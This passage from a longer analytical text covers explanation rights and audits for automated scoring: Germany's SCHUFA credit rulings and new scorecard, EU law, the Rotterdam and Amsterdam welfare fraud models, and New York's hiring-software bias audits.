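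He sued for an explanation. A court in Chemnitz rejected that part of his claim, but the appeal court in Dresden partly reversed the decision. The Dresden court ordered SCHUFA to tell him the weights of the criteria that influenced his score most strongly, and how informative the score was, though not the algorithm itself. SCHUFA appealed, and the BGH set aside everything the Dresden court had ordered against SCHUFA and sent the case back for a new hearing.

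The result favours SCHUFA much more than the reasons do. The BGH agreed that calculating the score is already a decision, even before SCHUFA sends it to anyone, and that the process is fully automated. It rejected the Dresden appeal court's judgment on a third condition, that the decision must significantly affect the person. The Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether the score had actually harmed the man, but the BGH held that he has a right to an explanation only if a company relied decisively on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with him.

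This could have made the right impossible to enforce, since he had no way of knowing how the bank had reached its decision. The BGH therefore lowered the standard of proof. The customer has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company, and that the company, or one affiliated with it, made an adverse decision at around the same time. Courts must then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. The BGH expressly rejected the stricter standards of the appeal courts in Berlin, Brandenburg, Hamm, Munich, Nuremberg and Stuttgart. German banking law obliges banks to assess creditworthiness themselves, but the BGH found that this duty does not show how much weight they give the score in practice.

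The customer's evidence consists of SCHUFA's own letter, which gives the dates on which SCHUFA sent out scores, and a dated refusal from the bank. To rebut the presumption, SCHUFA would probably need the bank's help, for example by providing a record showing that it refused the loan because the customer had just lost his job.

If the presumption holds, the 2023 letter was not good enough. SCHUFA has to explain which criteria it uses to assign a "++" or a "–" and how it weighs the types of data against each other. It also has to address obvious discrepancies, such as scores for the same bank that differ by a factor of ten. It does not have to provide a complex formula or describe each step of the calculation.

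SCHUFA had objected that such explanations would reveal a trade secret. The BGH did not accept this as a general answer, because even a real trade secret is not absolutely protected. A court or the supervisory authority has to weigh the competing interests, as the Court of Justice had ruled in the Austrian case. In 2014 a customer could not learn the weights at all, but now a customer can learn, after a refusal, at least how the types of data are weighted relative to each other.

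The BGH found two of the Dresden court's phrases too vague: the criteria that influence the score "most strongly", and the score's "informative value" (*Aussagekraft*). The man may now reword his requests. The request about informative value is likely to fail under the GDPR however he words it, because the BGH held that the right of access does not cover information about a model's scientific reliability. Article 15(1)(h) therefore entitles the affected person to an explanation, while auditing the model is left to others.

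This provision may not cover the base score either. SCHUFA maintains that it calculates this score only for customers' own information and never sends it to companies. If the Dresden court finds that to be true, nobody can have refused the man anything because of the score, and he would have no right under this provision to learn how SCHUFA calculated it.

Hubrig objects that the judgments turn a right to know into a tool for dealing with damage afterwards. People can demand an explanation of the weights only once they have been refused the loan or the flat, not out of curiosity or caution. This doesn't disadvantage someone who wants to contest a refusal, since they have already been refused, but it does disadvantage someone who plans to apply for a mortgage next year and wants to know what to put right beforehand, as well as anyone who wants to examine the bureau's criteria as a matter of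 public interest. By the time of the judgments, however, SCHUFA had begun to publish much of this information for a new score.

### Twelve criteria with published points

SCHUFA introduced its new score on 17 March 2026, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. The score ranges from 100 to 999 and is the sum of the points for twelve criteria. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score and stresses that companies and customers now see the same number. It is much like the scorecard with three features, except that customers can look up the points instead of inferring them.

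These are the ranges SCHUFA gives for six of the criteria:

| Criterion | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100 (default just settled) | 264 (none) |
| Enquiries and transactions for current accounts and credit cards in the past 12 months | 0 (three or more) | 117 (none) |
| Enquiries from outside banking in the past 12 months | 0 (four or more) | 99 (none or one) |
| Time at current address | 0 (up to 7 months) | 94 (20 years or more) |
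| Age of oldest credit card | 0 (under 6 months) | 81 (15 years or more) |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 (under 3 months) | 69 (20 years or more) |

Expatica also lists loan-related criteria, including instalment loans taken out in the past year and the time left to repay existing ones.

Payment defaults carry the most points of the six. A company can report an unpaid bill if, among other conditions, the customer has not disputed it and has not paid after at least two written reminders. While the default remains open, SCHUFA calculates no score at all and simply tells companies that a default exists. Once the customer has paid, SCHUFA keeps the entry for three years and awards points as follows:

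| | Points | Loss compared with no default |
|---|---|---|
| No default on record | 264 | 0 |
| Default just settled | 100 | 164 |
| Settled one year ago | 135 | 129 |
| Settled two years ago | 152 | 112 |
| Entry deleted after three years | 264 | 0 |

The customer regains 35 points after the first year, 17 after the second, and 112 on the day SCHUFA deletes the entry. Anyone who settled a debt two years and ten months ago and wants a loan would therefore do better to wait two months if they can. These figures help with recourse in a way that a reason code such as "payment history" could not.

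The points also help customers contest mistakes. A customer who finds somebody else's default on her record can tell her bank that the mistake lowered her score by between 112 and 164 points. She can calculate this by subtraction, whereas Glenn Rodríguez could not work out how much question 19 affected his score. She also learns that she should dispute a wrong bill in writing as soon as it arrives, since a company may not report a disputed bill in this way.

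Some of SCHUFA's rules would be hard to guess. It counts several enquiries or transactions for accounts and cards within 28 days as one, so a customer who wants a new current account and a new credit card does better to apply for both within that period. The first enquiry from a shop or phone company does not lower the score. An enquiry from a debt collector lowers it for twelve months, even before anyone has reported a default.

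Publishing the points also lets outsiders challenge them. For example, a woman who moved to Germany two months ago, opened her first bank account and credit card there, and has never missed a payment gets 264 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 264 points on four of the criteria. A man who has lived in the same house and kept the same bank and credit card for over 20 years, but settled a default yesterday, gets 100 + 94 + 81 + 69 = 344 points, 80 more than she does.

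SCHUFA cites statistics showing that people who have recently moved are more likely to get into payment difficulties. It also believes that an old credit card shows over time how responsibly its owner handles the additional obligation. These predictions may be sound on average. When Loi and colleagues called for operators to publish their criteria, they had in mind questions such as whether these predictions justify rating the newcomer below the man. Nobody could have asked that about the old letters with their pluses and minuses.

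"Completely transparent" is still too strong. The points do not show how often people with a given score default, which an auditor would want to know first, or where a bank sets its cut-off. SCHUFA itself points out that banks also use other data. A customer can therefore recalculate her 640 points exactly and still not know why one bank refused her and another did not.

There are also other scores. SCHUFA is replacing its old model step by step, and it also describes a set of industry scores that it calculates from grouped types of data. In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported on further scores that consumers do not see. If a company bases its refusal on one of those, the published table does not help the customer.

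The changeover brought complaints. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, analysed cases that people had brought to advice centres between March and May. Some reported that their scores had fallen sharply although neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. Some had asked SCHUFA why but had not received a concrete explanation of the factors or their weights. Because the study covers only people who sought advice, it can't show how many customers had such drops, or whether they outnumbered those whose scores rose.

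A fall of this kind does not prove that the new score is wrong, since equally good models can score the same person differently, as the two invented scorecards did. But the customer can't explain the change from the published points alone, because they cover only the new score, and the customer would also need the old weights.

### Section 37a

The BGH assessed letters from 2023 under the GDPR alone. Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act took effect on 20 November 2026, a month after the BGH's judgments. It creates the legal exception that scoring had needed since C-634/21 by allowing companies to make automated decisions based on credit scores if they meet its conditions. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a committee report from April, contains the text and the official reasons.

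Anyone who calculates such scores must now tell the person, on request and in plain language:

- which of their data and which criteria went into the score
- the weights of the criteria that influence it most strongly
- how informative the particular score is
- what scores the company has produced and who received them

The company must keep this information for a year. The wording of this duty does not require the person to have been refused first, which largely meets Hubrig's objection for credit scores. A court could still read such a condition into it. The October judgments will continue to govern GDPR requests about other kinds of automated decision.

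The second and third items use almost the same words that the BGH found too vague in the Dresden judgment. A statute can be more general than a court order, which has to be precise enough to enforce. Claimants will still have to specify what they want, for instance the weights of the five criteria with the most points, or they may lose on the same ground.

The third item also gives customers what the BGH had denied them under the GDPR. To convey how informative a score is, the committee suggests stating a Gini coefficient. This measures how well a score ranks people. Take every possible pair of one person who defaults and one who doesn't, and count how often the one who doesn't has the better score. Then:

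Gini = 2 × (share of pairs in the right order) − 1

Random guessing puts half of the pairs in the right order and has a Gini of 0, while a perfect score has a Gini of 1. COMPAS, which put 63.6% of pairs in the right order in Florida, would have a Gini of about 0.27. The Gini is useful to an auditor, but it is the same for every customer, and few customers will know what it means. The committee's other suggestion, to compare the person's score with those of other parts of the population, is easier to understand.

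Section 37a also bars scores from using age, sex, name, addresses, social-network data, payments into and out of bank accounts, or especially sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. The scores in the old letters used the customer's date of birth and sex. Until now the law had allowed address data as long as the score was not based on them alone. The committee thought this rule gave too little protection against discrimination and was too easy to get around.

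Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital industry, criticised the ban on address data for allowing no exceptions. Because the section bans address data outright, it may also rule out one of SCHUFA's own criteria, which awards up to 94 points for time at the current address. It is hard to know how long someone has lived at an address without using address records, even though the length of time does not show whether they live in a poor district, which is the usual worry about address data.

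The ban on using age is easier to circumvent. SCHUFA gives the full 69 points only to people whose oldest bank contract goes back at least 20 years, which hardly anybody under 38 can have. It counts only contracts that involve credit risk, such as loans, credit cards and accounts with an overdraft. Customers get the 81 points for their oldest credit card only if they have had it for at least 15 years. A 25-year-old therefore starts well short of the maximum, although age is not on the list of criteria. These criteria measure something that age does not, since a 60-year-old can also be new to credit, but the published points show that they favour older customers.

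In committee, the far-right party AfD argued that the bans would achieve little because the GDPR's exception for explicit consent remains, and applicants will agree to the use of the barred data if it gets them better terms. This worry is reasonable. Consent must be freely given to be valid under the GDPR, but a court would have to decide how freely an applicant who urgently needs a loan can give it.

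Finally, people can contest a decision based on a score, give their side and have a human decide. This right applies to each company's own decision, so a customer may have to ask SCHUFA to reconsider the score and the bank to reconsider the refusal. This brings back some of the earlier back-and-forth between the two companies, but both now have to answer the customer.

The committee estimated that this would cost the whole industry €170,000 a year. It assumed that people would send SCHUFA and about a dozen similar companies eight million enquiries a year, that 5% would get an unfavourable answer, and that 5% of those would contest it, which makes 20,000 cases. It allowed 15 minutes for each case, including the time to collect the data and write the reply, at €34 an hour. That is enough time for a clerk to discover that a default belongs to another customer with the same name, but not to write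 a letter about savings or an inheritance that was never included in the score.

Companies had also told the lawmakers that they already handled requests for information, and that the main change would be storing the data for a year. Six months later, the BGH found that SCHUFA's 2023 letter would not have been a sufficient explanation.

### The lender's duty and the AI Act

Section 37a came into force as part of a law implementing the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive. Article 18(8) of the directive lets applicants demand a clear explanation of the credit assessment from the lender if it involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation must include the assessment's logic, its risks and its effect on the decision. Applicants can also state their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. Lenders have had to comply since 20 November 2026.

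Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank can avoid it by having an employee make the final decision, provided the employee really does decide. The directive gives the applicant her rights in either case, because it applies whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing. It also covers what the bank did with the score, which SCHUFA's table leaves out.

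Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person who suffers an adverse decision based on a "high-risk" AI system also has the right to ask the organisation that used it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that assess people's creditworthiness.

| | Who must explain | What triggers the duty |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever made the automated decision, including a credit bureau | A solely automated decision with a significant effect |
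| Section 37a | Whoever calculates the score | A request |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | A credit check that involves automated processing |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the AI system | An adverse decision based on a high-risk system |

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment adopted that summer postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, so a lender can argue that it also applies only from December 2027.

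The answer matters little to borrowers, because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and most refused borrowers can use the directive or the GDPR. A lender might also argue that a sum of twelve published numbers is not an AI system. The article could matter more to people whom no credit law protects, such as a job applicant whom an employer rejects after software ranks the applications and a recruiter looks at the top of the list.

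## Auditing welfare fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam and Amsterdam have both used software to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. Officials made any later decision to refuse someone money, so a person selected by the software did not yet have a refusal to ask about, as a rejected loan applicant would. Most public knowledge of the two systems comes from auditors, who saw far more of them than ProPublica saw of COMPAS.

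### How Rotterdam ranked its welfare recipients

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people, too many to interview regularly. From 2017 to 2021 it ranked them with a model it had built with help from the consulting firm Accenture. The model gave each person a score between 0 and 1, and officials investigated those it ranked highest. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, put their number at about 1,000 a year. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led the city to cut people's benefits, demand money back or stop the payments altogether.

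The model used 315 features, including age, sex, neighbourhood, command of Dutch and caseworkers' opinions, some about a person's appearance. It was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees. Each tree sorts people into groups using up to nine yes-or-no questions and gives everyone in a group the same value. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The software adds up a person's values from all 500 trees and converts the sum into a score. Because a question about sex may follow one about age, being a woman can raise one person's score and barely affect another's. Rotterdam therefore could not have printed a table of points like SCHUFA's.

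Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the model and analysed it with the magazine WIRED. It sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Rotterdam was the only one of the dozens of cities it contacted that handed over the model itself, and getting all the material took nearly two years. The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each feature instead. The file with the charts accidentally included the data, without names or postcodes. The reporters decided to use the data and delete them after publication.

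The data did not show which people had broken the rules, so Braun and colleagues could not count the wrong flags from Rotterdam's formula, though they could run it on anyone they liked. ProPublica could count COMPAS's wrong flags but had to guess at the formula.

### Changing one characteristic at a time

To test how a person's sex affected the model's scores, Braun and colleagues made two copies of the data. They listed everyone as a man in one copy and as a woman in the other, changed nothing else, and scored both. They also compared the men and women in the original data. They counted a score as high if it would have been in the top 10% of the original data.

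| Comparison | What the reporters changed | How much likelier a high score was |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch against good Dutch | Language features | 2.2 times |
| Women against men | Sex | 1.25 times |
| People with money problems against others | Nothing (real records) | More than 2 times |
| Migrant mother against single Dutch man | Several features together | More than 5 times |

The results for parents show why the reporters needed both methods. In the real records, parents were about 1.7 times as common among the high scorers as in the data overall. When the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the difference came from other things parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship.

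Age affected the scores more than any other feature, and younger people scored higher. The model learned this pattern from training data that included only 52 people under 27. A representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880.

As with SHAP, some of the altered records described implausible people, such as a pensioner with a small child. The reporters repeated their tests on artificial records and got mostly similar results. A more serious limit is that a higher score is not necessarily a mistake, because an accurate model will rank people with money problems higher if they break the rules more often. Without the outcomes, the reporters couldn't tell whether the model ranked them too high.

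That defence is hard to sustain because the city's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. In a random sample, investigators had found some irregularity in 21% of cases. If the city's figure refers to this hit rate, 100 investigations based on the model would find irregularities in about 32 cases and none in the other 68, compared with 79 under random selection. The model would therefore spare 11 people a needless investigation, but using it more than doubled the chance of investigation for people who struggle with Dutch.

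The training data may also have biased the model. They came from random checks, anonymous tips, and campaigns against particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the random sample. If tips uncover more irregularities than campaigns, and women come to the city's attention through tips more often than men do, the model would learn to associate being a woman with breaking the rules, even if women break them no more often than men.

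Rotterdam's programmers had written a test for whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that nobody had run it. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) argues that the city could have found the bias by examining the model's categories before using it. The argument is convincing for language, since about 20 of the features concerned it and anyone could have read the list. But the list would not have shown how strongly each feature affected the score.

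Rotterdam last used the model in 2021, although some later accounts credit the 2023 investigation with ending it. The city's audit office warned of biased results in *gekleurde technologie* (Rekenkamer Rotterdam, 2021), and the city then planned a replacement. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage Ontwikkeling algoritme heronderzoeken (Pilotfase)* (2023), the new model would learn only from people whom the city had selected at random, and officials would be able to explain an individual's score. Training on random selections would have removed the distortion from tips and campaigns. But the city had paused the work by the summer of 2023, Meijer told the council in *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023).

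### Smart Check's fairness test

Amsterdam began designing its Smart Check model in 2019 and tried to avoid other cities' mistakes. It applied the model to new welfare applications. Normally a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to a city adviser's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which MIT Technology Review produced with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city wanted Smart Check to do the first reading so that investigators would bother fewer people and find errors more often.

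Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. This kind of model also learns from small trees, but it keeps each feature's contribution largely separate and then adds them up, so it works much like a scorecard in which the points for each feature follow a curve. Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. A score above 0.56 led to an investigation.

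Other features can stand in for nationality, so the city also compared the model's errors between groups. As with COMPAS, it could not make every measure equal and had to choose one. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
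| Wrongly flagged, out of all flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It considered the error rate among flagged people more a measure of efficiency.

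The chosen measure, the share of all applicants in each group who are wrongly flagged, understates the disparity among people whose applications are in order. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants who needed no investigation, they were 1.7 times as likely. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones merited investigation, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the city would have met its standard, but a non-Dutch applicant whose application was in order would still have had a 37% chance of being flagged, against 28% for a Dutch one.

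### Reweighting the data

In May 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of past applications, and staff re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which operators rarely do. They wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than people of other nationalities.

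The city responded by reweighting the training data, which means counting some past cases more heavily than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 needed investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 did. The designers can give each case this weight:

| | Needed investigation | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 |
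| Non-Western | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 |

Both groups now appear to need investigation equally often, so using a feature such as the number of addresses as a stand-in for nationality does not improve the model's predictions.

On the old applications, reweighting almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. The city's tests also found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the groups now differed more in the share of flags that were wrong. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, had also widened.

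The reporters could check this because Amsterdam gave them the code immediately and then ran their tests on the applicants' data, returning only totals. This protected the applicants' privacy, but the reporters had to trust the city's figures. They saw no sign of manipulation, though the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### The council that said no

The consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission all approved Smart Check, but the Participation Council, 15 people who represent welfare recipients, did not. The city first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. The council's criticism led the designers to use fewer features and drop age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that using an algorithm was therefore disproportionate.

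Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Slimme Check* (2024) describes the council's contribution as "valuable input", without mentioning that the council wanted the project stopped. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members were too afraid of another scandal. They had reason to be afraid, because a few years earlier the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to build risk profiles.

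Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that correcting for nationality might leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain districts. An auditor can check such combinations, but dividing people into smaller groups makes the error rates for each group less certain.

### What happened in the pilot

In a 2023 pilot, Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 new welfare applications through Smart Check, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The city's notice says the pilot ran from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August.

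The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but it increased it, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others, the reverse of the first test.

The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain because sources differ on whether they reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first reading, so the city had no human verdicts on those applications. The MIT Technology Review article, however, describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could only compare the model with how caseworkers had done on earlier applicants.

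In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. De Koning had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model.

### Why the tests did not predict the pilot

The excess of flags has a fairly simple explanation. More than half of the 3,400 past investigations in the training data concerned cases that merited one, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a model flags 70% of faulty applications and 20% of sound ones. Here is how it performs on 1,000 applications of each kind:

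| | Half are faulty | 5% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 350 | 35 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 190 |
| Share of flags that are right | 78% | 16% |

The model distinguishes faulty from sound applications equally well in both columns, but it is far less useful when most applications are sound. The actual change was probably greater, because the sound cases in the training data had all looked suspicious enough to investigate, so the data included few, if any, ordinary ones. Lighthouse Reports points out that a higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but it would not necessarily have corrected the bias.

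The labels were another weakness, because whether an application "merited investigation" was partly a matter of opinion, as the city admitted. If officials were quicker to find fault with one group's paperwork, the model would learn the same bias. A test that used those officials' judgments as the right answers would then count the model's wrong flags as correct.

The pilot was also small. Suppose it wrongly flagged 44 women and 36 men out of equal numbers of women and men. Women would have been wrongly flagged 22% more often, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about four times in ten. With 160 wrong flags instead of 80, chance would still produce such a difference nearly one time in four. Chance may therefore explain part of the reversal between men and women, and part of the 14% difference in the first test.

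Lighthouse Reports found the reversal by nationality harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected. The designers had set the weights to offset a difference between nationalities in old investigations. If that difference was smaller among new applicants, the same weights would have biased the model against Dutch nationals.

### Whether Amsterdam should have tried

The outcome can count as a success for auditing. Amsterdam decided in advance what to measure, measured it, and gave up the model after a few months when the results were bad. Rotterdam had used its model for four years while leaving an available bias test unused. Smart Check cost Amsterdam roughly €535,000, a modest loss compared with the €2.4 million a year the city had hoped to save.

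Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping it also meant going back to caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased. Amsterdam has postponed its promised report on that bias several times. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, but did not think this justified the new one.

If about 97% of applicants are honest, scoring all of them may be disproportionate even with a perfectly fair model. The critics' case therefore does not depend on the pilot's results, and no bias test can settle it. The trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) had urged Rotterdam to help recipients with their paperwork instead of profiling them. Bagchi (2025), in *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten*, a study for the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, found strong support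 for this idea in Amsterdam's own documents. The city states in them that 95% of applications arrive unclear or incomplete, so a better form might have made the model unnecessary.

A better form was cheaper to try and carried no risk of discrimination by algorithm, and the city could have measured its effect before scoring anyone. It wouldn't reveal hidden savings, though, and somebody would still have to choose whom to investigate. The evidence supports Groot Wassink's decision to stop much more than the decision to begin, on which the elected city council never voted. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, learned of Smart Check in the month the pilot was due to start, after it had been in development for years.

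### What recipients could find out

By 2021, auditors had found that welfare recipients in Rotterdam couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to a WIRED story republished by the Pulitzer Center. The city also kept this from the officials who interviewed them, who were supposed to treat everyone alike, however they had been selected. This stopped a high score from influencing the interview, but it also meant that the only official recipients met could not tell them why they were there.

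The city maintained that the interview was a routine check, not a fraud investigation, and that most recipients had little need to worry about it. Meijer told the council that it mostly turned up mistakes that needed correcting. This offers some reassurance about the interview, but not about how recipients were selected for it. A recipient could fight a benefit cut in court, as a divorced mother named Albine Grumböck did successfully in the 1980s after a neighbour from the welfare office spied on her. But the court in such a case decides whether the recipient broke a rule, so she would not have learned from it that poor Dutch had made an investigation more likely.

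Amsterdam told the public more. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, lists the kinds of data that Smart Check used and explains what happened after the model flagged an application: one official checked whether the case was worth investigating, another investigated, and a third decided on the application. An applicant could learn how the system worked, but not whether it had flagged her. The city last edited the entry in September 2025 and marked the model as out of use, but the entry still describes it as fairer and more effective than staff and omits the result of the pilot.

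Article 22 of the GDPR gave applicants little help because officials made the final decisions. After the SCHUFA rulings, a flagged applicant might argue that the score was itself a decision because officials relied on it so heavily. She would first have to know about the flag, and then show that an investigation affected her significantly. A right of appeal would probably not have persuaded recipients to trust the models. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports on a study in which the prospect of an appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in such systems only slightly.

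### Rules and practice since 2025

Registration was still voluntary in late 2025. That September, Bagchi counted 1,074 algorithms in the Algorithm Register, including 66 from Amsterdam and 18 from Rotterdam. Rotterdam's audit office had identified at least 60 advanced and possibly risky algorithms there. Breda had registered none, although journalists had shown that the city used data to search poor districts for fraud without a legal basis. The register has since grown to 1,486 entries, but because registration is voluntary, readers cannot tell from it which algorithms are missing. The EU's AI Act will require registration of high-risk systems, though its main obligations for such systems now start only in December 2027.

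Bagchi also asked the ten largest Dutch cities for their impact assessments of fraud and risk-profiling algorithms, and received usable documents from only four. Rotterdam ignored a formal warning and published some documents seven months after the request, without telling her. She considers the legal basis for Smart Check weak, because Amsterdam relied on a general power to investigate whether benefits are lawful.

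Rotterdam has since drawn up stricter rules. In October 2025, Versteeg (2025) presented the city council with *Rotterdams Algoritmekader 2025-2028*, a framework that requires officials to consider using no algorithm before they adopt one. It also requires a human rights assessment for high-risk uses. Guidance on bias and on explaining algorithms to residents was still to come.

Rotterdam was selecting people for welfare checks at random in early 2023, and that year 89% of the checks found the benefit lawful, according to Meijer (2024), in *Afdoeningsvoorstel motie 'Check de gemeentelijke check'*. The city planned to include a leaflet in plain Dutch with each invitation, explaining the check and the person's right to bring someone along.

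The Amsterdam welfare adviser Harry Bodaar said in 2025 that the city would not use AI again to assess welfare applications. De Zwart had suggested that the city look instead for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. The city has taken a small step in that direction with the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, in use since July 2025, which identifies qualifying requests for local tax relief. An official still makes the final decision. Applicants whom the tool overlooks may have to wait longer, but they do not come under suspicion as a result.

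## New York City's compulsory audits of hiring software

Reporters obtained the Rotterdam and Amsterdam models because city governments are subject to freedom-of-information requests and oversight by elected councils. Private employers are not, so New York City requires them to pay for an audit of their hiring software and publish the result. The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial decision software.

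### What the law requires

The law applies to software that uses statistics, machine learning or other AI to score, classify or rank people who apply for a job or promotion in the city. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year, according to the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). DCWP enforces the law and can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

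The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. It must also tell candidates, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it, such as a law protecting disabled candidates. Local Law 144 does not give rejected candidates a right to learn their score or the reason for the rejection.

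Whether the law applies depends on how much the employer relies on the tool. It covers software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment, which under DCWP's rules means that the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same software. The first gives the score a weight of 40%, the CV 35% and a written test 25%, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 30% and the CV and the test 35% each, so it needs no audit as long as the score never overrules the rest, though a candidate could not tell the two employers apart.

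### How auditors calculate the impact ratio

The audit consists mainly of one calculation. The auditor divides the number of people selected from each group by the number who applied, which gives the group's selection rate. Then:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a tool picks 45 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants for interviews. The selection rates are 0.45 and 0.30, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.45 = 0.67. Auditors calculate this ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Black women.

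American federal agencies have long compared such ratios with a guideline of four-fifths, or 0.8, and generally treat a lower ratio as evidence that a selection method harms a group. In the example, the tool would have had to pick 36 women to reach 0.8. The guideline is a rule of thumb. An employer can defend a low ratio by showing that the method is necessary for the job, and applicants can still sue over a higher one. The guideline also works badly with small numbers. If a tool selects 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.75, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 1.

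Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. It does not stop an employer from using a tool with a ratio of 0.67, or even 0.10, as long as the employer publishes the figure.

Some tools score everyone and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median of the whole sample. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women did, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33.

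### What the ratio leaves out

A program that selected applicants by lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1 for every large group, but it would not help the employer identify who can do the job. A test of lifting strength for warehouse work might have a low ratio for women and still predict performance well. To check whether a tool predicts performance, the auditor would need to know how applicants later performed. The employer knows this only for the people it hired, just as a lender sees repayments only from the people it approved.

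The audit also doesn't cover age or disability. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal lawsuit over software that automatically rejected older applicants. Such a program could still have a ratio of 1 for every race and both sexes.

The ratio, like the invented lender's error rates, cannot show which rejections were wrong. If women had been selected at the same rate as men, 15 more of them would have been interviewed, but the ratio does not identify which women they are.

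Averages can hide differences even between the groups that the audit does compare. The law lets auditors pool records from different jobs and different employers, as in this example:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 (group B) |
| Finance jobs | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 (group A) |
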